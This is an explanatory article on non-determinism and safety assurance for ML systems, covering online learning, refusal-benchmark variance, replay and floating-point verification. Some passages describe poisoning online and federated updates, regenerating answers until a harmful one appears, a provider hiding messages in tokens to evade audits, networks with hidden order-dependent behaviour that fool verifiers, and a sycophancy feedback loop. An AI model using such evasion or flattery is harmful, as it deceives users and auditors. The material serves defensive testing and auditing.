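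Mixing the batch's mean with the training mean helps when the camera has not changed, but it cannot solve the problem in general. A batch of values near 3 could come from an empty road filmed with the new camera or a crowded street filmed with a camera that adds 1, and no formula can distinguish the two from the batch alone. Developers can collect a more varied set of frames before adapting, or regularly restore the original parameters. They should also test the method on complete drives in their recorded order, because shuffling the frames removes the correlation that causes the failure.

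### Learning from every input

In online learning, the model updates its weights after each new example:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(x_t)

Here x_t is the example at step t, with its correct answer if the method needs one. L is the model's error on that example, the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Because the gradient depends on the current weights, the order of the examples affects the result.

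For example, a car could learn how strongly its brakes respond by predicting the deceleration as θp, where p is the pressure on the pedal. If the measured deceleration is y and the error is ½(θp − y)², each update is

θ ← θ − η(θp − y)p

Initially, θ = 0 and η = 0.1. Example A has p = 1 and y = 2, and example B, on a wetter road, has p = 2 and y = 2.

| Order | θ after the first example | θ after the second example |
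|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.56 |

At a pressure of 5, the first car's model predicts a deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, and the second car's predicts 2.8. If each car computed both gradients at θ = 0 and applied them together, θ would be 0.6 whichever example came first. Grouping examples in this way therefore removes the effect of order within each group, apart from rounding differences.

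In this one-weight model, later examples gradually erase the difference. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because further training can take two slightly different sets of weights to different solutions.

Updating a model on new examples can make it forget what it learned from old ones. In the brake model, each example with p = 1 removes 10% of the gap between θ and the value that fits current conditions. After 44 such examples on ice, θ has moved 99% of the way from its dry-road value to the value that fits ice. Mixing stored dry-road examples into the updates slows this forgetting, but θ then settles at a value between the two that fits neither surface exactly.

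A model's outputs can influence the data it learns from, creating a feedback loop. If users reward agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable, which can lead to more rewards. User ratings of GPT-4o probably contributed to a slow version of this loop, in which the model changed only through OpenAI's training runs. Test-time adaptation methods that make predictions more confident can also reinforce wrong ones.

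**Poisoned data.** An attacker can supply examples that teach the model something false. A single false reading of y = 100 at p = 1 would raise the brake model's θ from 0.52 to about 10.5. Limiting the size of each step prevents this jump, but an attacker can still move the weights gradually with many small errors. Hu and Prakash list data poisoning among the main security risks for embedded systems.

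"Drift" can refer to a change in the world or in the model's own behaviour. The world can drift away from a frozen model's training data, as when new types of vehicle appear on the roads, and online learning is meant to correct for this. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, uses "model drift" to mean a change in the model's behaviour. It gives the example of a hosted travel assistant that, after an unannounced update, starts to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first.

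### Learning across a fleet

Fleet learning combines what many devices have learned. In a common method, federated averaging, each device trains on its own data and sends its new weights to a server, which computes

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / N) θₖ

where θₖ are the weights from device k, nₖ is the number of examples it used and N is the total number of examples. The result depends on which devices respond in time, so a repeat of the same round can give different weights.

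The shared version can be easier to test than separate learning, because developers can check it before sending it out. If 10,000 cars each learned alone, their models would soon all differ, and developers would learn little about the rest by testing one. But a fault in the shared weights reaches every car. The average is also easy to manipulate. If 1,000 devices contribute equally, one that multiplies its change by 1,000 shifts the shared weights by the full original change. The server can limit the size of each contribution or use the median instead of the average.

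### Why old test results do not carry over

A test result applies to one combination of weights, software and conditions. In the example with 10,000 cases, the old version succeeded on 9,500, but its record doesn't show which 150 of those the new version will fail.

Old results can still help if developers measure how often the two versions disagree. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version fails too or the two give different outputs. The new failure rate therefore satisfies

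p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the rate of disagreement. If the old version had no failures in 100,000 independent scenarios, its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the two versions also agree on another 100,000 scenarios, d has the same limit, and p_new is below about 6 in 100,000 with at least 90% confidence.

This argument works for small changes, such as new serving software that rarely alters a decision, but it gives a very loose limit after a larger update. In the earlier example, p_old is 5% and the versions disagree on at least 4% of cases, so the formula gives an upper limit of at least 9% for the new version's error rate, although the true rate is 4%.

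### Testing and releasing an update

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that developers run on every new version. They need to compare results case by case, because negative flips (right to wrong) and positive flips (wrong to right) offset each other in the total. With b negative and c positive flips among N cases, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(b + c) / N. For 150 negative and 250 positive flips in 10,000 cases, this is 0.2 percentage points, so the one-point gain is clear. With 500 cases and the same flip rates, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. For dangerous situations, developers can require that there be no negative flips, regardless of average accuracy.

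The test suite should also run when the weights have not changed. *AI Assurance* recommends testing prompts continuously, because ordinary monitoring of errors and delays does not detect changes in answer quality. After its three faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A suite can find only the problems its cases cover, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy only after the rollback.

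In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs alongside the old one, but its outputs control nothing. Developers can measure d without knowing the correct answers, but they cannot observe the consequences of the new version's decisions. If the new version would have braked earlier, the car still follows the old version's command, and the next camera frame shows the result of that command.

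A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users or vehicles first. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is a 45% chance that none of the first 100 requests shows it, but only a 2% chance for the first 500. Someone or something must also recognise the bad answers. Users may not, as in OpenAI's trial, where they liked the new version. The first group should also cover the relevant conditions, since a release to cars in summer cannot reveal a problem with snow. A runtime monitor, which checks outputs during operation, can limit the harm until the fault is found.

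Developers of a system that learns in service can limit how far its weights move from the tested values. They need to cap the total distance at R, rather than only the size of each step, because many small steps can add up. In the linear model with margin g = w·x + b, if b stays fixed, moving w by at most R changes the margin by at most R‖x‖. With R = 0.05 and ‖x‖ = 4, no decision with a margin above 0.2 can flip. In a deep network, small changes can grow from layer to layer, so the same limit on the weights gives a much weaker guarantee.

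If an update still causes harm, developers can roll back to the previous version, provided they have kept the old software, settings and prompts as well as the weights. An online learner needs regular snapshots, but a snapshot taken after an attacker began supplying false data may already contain some of the damage. Rollback also takes time, about 24 hours in the case of GPT-4o. In the example with 10,000 cases, it repairs the 150 negative flips but brings back the 250 errors that the update had corrected.

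## How does non-determinism mislead safety tests and investigations?

Suppose a car's vision system misses a pedestrian on one in ten replays of the same recorded drive. A single test then has a 90% chance of passing. Many software teams rerun a failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. Under that rule, the faulty system passes 99% of the time, because it fails only if it misses the pedestrian twice in a row.

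Varying outputs can also cause false alarms. They make it harder to check which model a company actually ran and, after an accident, to reconstruct what a system did.

### Refusals that change between runs

Safety benchmarks for language models send harmful requests and count how often the model refuses. Most send each request only once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined whether one answer is representative by sending 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five labels at one temperature were not all the same:

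| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Many of these flips are less alarming than a change from refusal to harmful help. On average, 24.9% of requests flipped across their 20 runs, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Flips were concentrated where the right answer is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. With Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

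Larsen attributes the flips at temperature 0 to rounding differences in batched inference and to inconsistency in the judge, which sampled its answers at temperature 1. Qwen2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. Llama gave identical text for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only 1. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, but only one or two of Llama's roughly 45. The Llama result is therefore much better evidence that the model's own behaviour varies.

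The paper also reports that a single run agrees with the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. This figure is for Llama alone and combines all four temperatures. A single run agreed with the majority of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All three figures are slightly too high because the single run counts toward the majority.

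Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, also repeated safety tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their main measure is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, and rerunning a test changed it by 1 to 6 percentage points. A three-point difference between two models on such a test may therefore be only variation between runs.

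Neither study included a large or current commercial model. Larger models may refuse more consistently, but these results can't show whether they do.

### How many runs does it take to see a rare fault?

If a fault appears in a share q of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 runs, which is about 3,000. For small q, the number needed is roughly 3/q:

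| Fault appears in | Missed by 20 runs | Missed by 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 runs | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 29,956 |

A service that answers a million requests a day would produce the one-in-1,000 fault about 1,000 times a day.

Developers face the same problem when they check a repair. If a fault appears in one run out of 20 and the repair does nothing, ten new runs will all pass 60% of the time. Developers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an unrepaired fault again.

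The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred runs at temperature 0 on an idle server may all perform identical arithmetic, in which case the tester learns no more than from one run. The tester has to vary whatever triggers the fault, such as server load. In Shanmugavelu and colleagues' experiments, some classifications flipped only when other work was running on the GPU.

Repetition also uses up runs that could have covered more situations. Suppose a tester has N runs in total and runs each prompt n times. The variance of the estimated average failure rate is

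(nB + W) / N

where B is the variance of the failure rate between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. The result is smallest when n = 1. For estimating an average, then, it is better to test many prompts once than a few prompts many times. Repetition is necessary for finding out which prompts fail occasionally.

Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that tests with one to three runs per prompt substantially underestimate risk. A first experiment ran each prompt 100 times at each temperature. About 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. These averages don't show how much answers to the same prompt varied. An overall rate of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails occasionally, or that 5.5% of prompts fail every time, in which case a single run per prompt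 would have found every failure.

For a later comparison of four models, including GPT-4o, Broadwater planned 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0 but 20 at temperature 0.8, reasoning that failures appear more readily when outputs vary more. Twenty runs are enough to catch common failures, but if a prompt fails once in 100 runs on average, they would miss the failure 82% of the time. Larsen instead recommends more runs at higher temperatures, because a single answer is less representative there.

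### False alarms from settings that nobody fixed

An uncontrolled difference between two runs can look like a hardware fault. Llama 3.2's template adds the date to each prompt, and in Cooper and colleagues' tests, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to depend on the GPU until the researchers held the date constant.

The changed date also looked like an effect of the random seed. A team that trusted the first results might have rejected kernels that worked correctly. The other two models tested were unaffected because their templates contain no date.

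Repeating a run on the same GPU would not necessarily have revealed the mistake. If a team runs the A100 twice on Monday and the H100 once on Tuesday, the two A100 runs match and the H100 seems to cause the difference. Alternating between the GPUs on both days would separate the effects of date and hardware. A more direct check is to compare the exact tokens that reach the model before comparing its outputs.

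### Driving simulators

A driving simulator calculates in small time steps how vehicles and pedestrians move, and sends the resulting images to the driving software. If the simulated world keeps moving while the software computes, the speed of the test computer affects the test result.

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its camera detects a stationary obstacle 26 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The result depends on how long the software takes to send the brake command:

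| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 0.4 m | stops 0.6 m before the obstacle |
| 70 milliseconds | 1.4 m | hits it at about 2.5 m/s |

A busy test computer could cause the longer delay in one run but not the next, so the same software would pass one test and fail the other. Whether developers notice a timing fault can also depend on which computer they use for testing, since the path estimates in Sagmeister and colleagues' replays varied between runs on some processors but not on others.

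Pausing the simulated world until the software has responded removes most of this variation but also hides real delays. Developers can use the paused mode to find errors in the software's decisions, and can test timing separately on the car's own computer.

Unstable simulations also make automatic searches for dangerous situations less reliable. Suppose a search runs 1,000 scenarios once each. In every scenario, the car would pass a cyclist with an average gap of 2 metres over many runs, but timing makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the variation follows a bell curve, the smallest of the 1,000 gaps will be about 0.4 metres. The search will report a near miss, but a rerun of that scenario will probably give a gap close to 2 metres. Developers should rerun the worst cases before they change the software to deal with them. Rerunning only the worst cases will still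 miss any dangerous scenario that looked safe in its single run.

### Replay after an accident

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian, detected the pedestrian too late, or made a poor decision with correct information. A replay can answer this if it reproduces what the system did. They therefore need a record of all five things that determine the output:

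| What to record | In a car | In a language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | images as the model received them, with arrival times | exact tokens, including hidden instructions |
| Weights θ | version and cryptographic hash of the weights | the same |
| State s | the tracker's memory when the recording starts | conversation, tool results and cached work |
| Computing conditions c | chip, software versions, kernels that ran, order of messages | the same, plus how the server grouped the work |
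| Random draw r | seed, if there is one | seed and decoder settings |

The record should also include the original outputs of each component. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the replay matches the accident. If the replayed detector reproduces its original outputs but the planner doesn't, they know the record is missing something that affected the planner.

A car with eight two-megapixel cameras, recording raw images at 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, would produce 720 megabytes a second, or 2.6 terabytes an hour. It could keep only the last 30 seconds, about 22 gigabytes, and save them permanently after a collision or hard braking. But if the car passed very close to a pedestrian without detecting them, nothing would trigger the permanent save. Compressed images need less space, but a replay must then decode them exactly as the car did, since differences in JPEG decoding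 can change a model's output.

The text of a 10,000-token conversation fills only 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Replaying the conversation exactly is harder, because an ordinary server's rounding depends on how many other requests it was processing, and that number can change at every token. Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to record that number. Replaying an agent's run must also use the recorded result of each tool call, because a second web search could return different pages and a second payment order would send real money.

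Cooper and colleagues note that companies in finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response for an audit. Exact replay also lets investigators test explanations. If a car failed to brake, for example, they can brighten one image, run the system again and attribute any change in its decision to the brightness. If the system varies between replays, they have to run it many times with both the original and the brightened image and compare how often it brakes. Even then, a failure to brake in 3 of 100 replays shows that the failure was possible, but not what caused it on the day.

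### Checking which model a provider ran

A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. Monitoring like Chauvin and colleagues' can detect that a service has changed, but not which model it now runs. An auditor who has the advertised weights can check individual answers against them.

If the provider claims to use greedy decoding, the auditor runs the prompt and the provider's answer through the advertised model in one pass and checks whether the model's top token at each position matches the answer. Generating a new answer would be less useful, because one different token could change the rest of the text.

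Because of rounding, even an honest provider's answer will not always match. Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that moving to another GPU model changes the top token at roughly 0.3% of positions, or about three mismatches in a 1,000-token answer. A substitute model that chose a different token at 5% of positions would produce about 50. If the auditor raises an alarm at more than ten mismatches, an honest answer triggers it only about 0.03% of the time, assuming that mismatches are independent. In practice they cluster where several wordings are almost equally likely, so the auditor should set the threshold from tests on honest answers.

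The size of the margin also helps show whether rounding caused a mismatch. When two types of GPU first disagreed on a token in ordinary 16-bit inference, the median margin was 0.125. A mismatch where the advertised model prefers its top token by a margin of 3 is much harder to explain by rounding.

For sampled answers, the provider can record the seed so the auditor can recompute each random draw. Without the seed, the auditor can only check whether the chosen tokens are about as probable as they should be, which is a weaker test.

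Rounding differences can also help the auditor, because they usually repeat exactly when the set-up is the same. With the same GPU model, software and batches, the auditor should get the same scores to the last bit. Any discrepancy then suggests that the provider's set-up differs from its description, for instance in how it divides the model among several GPUs. If the auditor uses a different GPU model, rounding differences from the hardware can hide such a small change. A coarser format for the weights or a different method of computing attention may still be detectable, because it tends to change the scores more.

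Any tolerance for mismatches also lets a dishonest provider choose some of the tokens. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. If the auditor accepts either token at those positions, the provider can choose between them about ten times in a 1,000-token answer, which is enough to hide a ten-bit message. If more exact arithmetic allowed a tolerance of 0.001, only about one position in 10,000 would offer such a choice.

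A provider might also run the advertised model only when it expects an audit. To prevent this, it can be required to publish a hash of every record before the auditor picks a random sample. If the provider used a substitute model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. The auditor still needs access to the weights, which companies with closed models would probably give only to a trusted third party.

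### Does deterministic testing hide rare harmful answers?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference makes safety testing worse. Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, and if that answer is safe, the test records no risk. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability q when it samples. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

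1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1% and 16 attempts, this is about 15%. An attacker can keep pressing the "regenerate" button until a harmful answer appears.

The formula is correct for independent samples, and Larsen's data support the concern. Of 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 produced full compliance in at least one of 20 runs. For half of those 454, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average.

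The figures in *Stochastic CHAOS* itself are less convincing. The paper compares the share of attack prompts that produce a harmful greedy answer with the share that produce at least one harmful answer in eight samples. These are four of its seven models:

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight harmful | Difference | Difference as a share of the eight-sample rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
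| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

It is unclear whether these numbers are measurements. The paper describes tests on real benchmarks, but it introduces this table's results with the words "In our simulations" and calls the numbers in a similar table on reasoning "simulated values". The results are also hard to reconcile. One chart's caption gives rates of 10% to 30% for many models with 16 or 32 samples, but in the table every model but one exceeds 30% with eight, and extra samples cannot lower the rate. The table is therefore best treated as an illustration of the argument.

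Even if the numbers are real, they compare one attempt with eight. That comparison is reasonable for an attacker who can try eight times, but it doesn't show that greedy decoding understates the risk of a single answer. Greedy decoding can also overstate that risk, for example when the greedy answer is harmful but 70% of sampled answers are refusals. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although this may be because some answers were too incoherent to help. Broadwater, by contrast, found more failures at higher temperatures.

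Joshi and colleagues also claim that the gap between greedy and sampled risk grows as models become more capable. But for the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the gap is nearly constant, at 25 to 27 points. Only the share in the last column keeps rising, mainly because the greedy rate falls.

The argument applies to testing one greedy answer per prompt, not to making the arithmetic repeatable. With batch-invariant kernels, a tester can draw 1,000 answers using 1,000 recorded seeds, count the harmful ones and reproduce any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that regression tests and forensic investigations need exact repeatability.

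To estimate risk, developers should use the same decoder settings as the product and let seeds and server load vary as they do in normal use. If users can regenerate answers, the test should allow as many attempts as the product does. Outside testers may have to sample, since some commercial models no longer accept a temperature setting. To find the cause of a failure, developers should instead hold the seed, the cached work and the batch constant so that they can change one thing at a time.

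## How can engineers bound a system whose outputs do not repeat?

Engineers can accept a system whose outputs vary if they can show that every output stays within safe limits, or that outputs exceed those limits less often than a stated rate. Proofs can cover every input in a region, and tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. A simple backup system can limit the harm when the main one fails.

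One example is an emergency braking system in which a neural network checks a car's camera images for obstacles, estimates their distance and triggers the brakes. All the numbers for this car are invented.

### From one correct output to a safe set

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears 48 metres ahead, and it covers 8 metres before the brakes take effect. It must then stop within the remaining 40 metres, which requires a deceleration of at least 20² / (2 × 40) = 5 metres per second squared. If the brakes can deliver at most 8, any command between 5 and 8 is safe. Replays that command 6.1 and 6.3 both avoid the collision, while a system that commands 4.9 every time hits the obstacle.

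In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write such a requirement as

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

which means that every input in the region D_in must give an output in the safe set D_out. For a system whose outputs vary, the requirement has to hold for every permitted state, computing condition and random draw:

F(x, θ, s, c, r) ∈ D_out

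If nobody can guarantee that the output stays in the safe set, engineers can instead require that it leaves the set with probability at most δ. They have to specify whether δ applies to each frame or to a longer event. At 20 frames per second, one failure per million frames is one about every 14 hours. For an automatic brake, the failure rate per encounter with an obstacle is more informative, because a missed frame does no harm if the next frame triggers the brakes in time.

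The same idea works for checking a computation that someone else has run. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for verifying neural-network results, accepts a result if each operation's output lies within a region based on theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors, rather than requiring identical bits.

Some safe sets are much easier to check than others. If a language-model agent may not pay more than €100 without approval, an ordinary program can check every payment, whatever text the model writes. A ban on harmful advice also defines a set of permitted answers, but no simple program can decide which answers are in it.

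### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a region. One method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range. If a score is 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the final range lies inside the safe set, the verifier has proved that the network meets the requirement.

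A faster method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin on an image is m, no change of size ε or less can alter the decision as long as

m > Lε

With m = 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the margin cannot fall below 0.3. The constant L is quick to compute from the weights but usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, so the check fails to certify many safe images.

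These proofs normally cover small changes to a stored image. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a proof for 10,000 test images does not cover the new images a camera records on the street. Networks with more than a few million neurons also remain difficult to verify, according to Manino and colleagues. Randomised smoothing works on larger networks, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

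### Proofs that fail on a real computer

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched for a small change that did alter it in real software. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Ordinary images would produce far fewer failures, because the test images had been adjusted to the limit of what the verifier could prove.

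Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1. The researchers hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result to switch it to wrong answers. On a GPU, one of their networks classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

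Researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in a network sensitive to numerical precision and in the hardest of three networks sensitive to order. This last network never misbehaved in the eight software and hardware set-ups they tried, although some possible order would have triggered the hidden behaviour. An ordinary network contains no such behaviour, so the result matters most to a company that receives a network from a supplier it does not trust.

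Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is reliable if the verifier follows the deployed system's exact order, precision and rounding rules. An alternative is to add a rounding allowance large enough for any order, using the summation error bound for dot products. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this by changing the check to

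m − Lε − E > 0

where E limits the combined rounding error on the original image and on any changed image within distance ε. With m = 0.9 and Lε = 0.6, the image passes if E is below 0.3.

Murray first searched for failures of the check without E and found none among the certified test images of three ordinary image classifiers at the usual values of ε. He then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating-point arithmetic the large numbers make the rounding error about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a counterexample, and the new check rejected all 24 images.

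The rounding allowance reduces the share of test images that the method can certify:

| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Any order of additions | Any order, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure how far rounding had moved its internal values. The check takes a few milliseconds per image, but these are small networks, and the one for colour photographs is only 57.74% accurate. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that the processor rounds every operation to the nearest value, so it would not automatically apply to tensor cores. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

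Verifying the program code directly would cover such details in principle. Manino and colleagues give an example of a fault that does not appear in exact arithmetic. The function x / (|x| + 1) should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger number. They also tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest.

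Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a verifier is right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software and required its input to meet the limits exactly. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results in other software.

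### What tests without a failure can show

The formula for missing a rare fault also works in reverse. If n independent tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the rate at which the chance of such a result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If the emergency brake passes 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, or 3/n for n tests. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

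The tests must again be independent and represent the conditions of use. Replaying 30 recordings 100 times each is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. Tests run before a repair no longer count. If a team tests ten versions and releases the one that happens to pass, the limit is too optimistic.

Confirming very low failure rates requires impractical amounts of testing. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously with unchanged software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

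Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that an observer considers all failure rates equally likely at first and then sees a program run for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another T hours is

t / (t + T)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is one half, and the chance of running another million is about 0.1%. Confidence that a system will run much longer without failing has to come from other evidence, such as a proof or a design simple enough to analyse completely.

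### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. For the emergency brake, the dangerous error is to overestimate the distance to an obstacle. Engineers could limit it as follows:

1. They collect n = 999 encounters that played no part in training and measure the true distance in each.
2. For each encounter, they subtract the true distance from the detector's estimate.
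3. They sort these errors from lowest to highest and take the error at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. With α = 1%, k is 990. Suppose that this error, q, is 1.8 metres.
4. In service, the car subtracts q from every estimate, so it treats an obstacle at an estimated 30 metres as if it were at 28.2.

The probability that the true distance is at least as large as the adjusted one is then at least 1 − α, or 99%. This holds if the 999 old encounters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds even if the detector is inaccurate, but q is then larger. The detector's outputs may also vary between runs, if they vary in the same way during calibration and in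 service. Calibrating on an idle computer and then driving with a busy one could break this condition.

The 99% is an average over all encounters. If a tenth of them happen at night, coverage could be 100% by day and 90% at night. The 99% also applies to only one estimate per encounter. A car makes many estimates as it approaches an obstacle, so the chance that at least one is wrong is higher than 1%. To cover the whole approach, engineers can calibrate on the largest error in each encounter. The method doesn't help when the detector misses an obstacle completely, because there is no estimate to adjust.

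The guarantee no longer holds if conditions drift after calibration. For example, if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and a dirty lens makes them 50% larger, coverage falls from 99% to 94%, and dangerous overestimates become six times as common. Updating the model also invalidates the guarantee, because the stored errors came from the old weights. Engineers can restore it by running the new version on the same calibration images, provided they kept the images and did not train on them. With online learning, they would have to recalibrate after every change to the weights.

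Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method widens the range after each error and narrows it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate close to the target even when conditions change. It needs the true answer soon after each prediction, and a run of errors can still occur before the range has widened enough.

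### Dividing an error budget

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mostly studied topics such as robustness, uncertainty and verification separately. An error budget is one way to combine the evidence. Engineers set a limit for the whole system and divide it among the possible causes of failure. The total probability is at most the sum of the separate ones,

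P(failure) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄

even if the causes are related.

Suppose that the detector may fail to trigger the brakes in time in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. The budget could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Cause | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0 | proof that rounding changes a score by at most 0.001 |
| Sensor noise and difficult scenes | 60 | about 6,800 independent encounters without a miss |
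| Timing | 10 | about 41,000 encounters on the car's own computer under varied load, none late |
| Updates | 30 | about 13,700 encounters on which the old and new versions make the same decision |
| Total | 100 | |

The platform needs no allowance because the engineers use a stricter threshold in their tests. The car brakes when the score exceeds 0.5, but the tests count an obstacle as detected only if the score exceeds 0.502. Two runs can differ by at most 0.002, so the car would also brake for any obstacle counted as detected if the additions were done in a different order. If a network is too large to prove such a limit, the engineers could use integer arithmetic or add an allowance based on repeated runs.

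The engineers need more tests than 3/n would suggest because they are setting three separate limits. If each limit has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. They therefore use 98.3% confidence for each, which replaces 3/n with 4.1/n.

The allowance for updates covers only one, so the engineers have to repeat the full encounter test with the new version before they release another. If the new version disagrees with the old one too often, they can keep the old one or roll back to it.

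A safety case sets out such evidence as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system.

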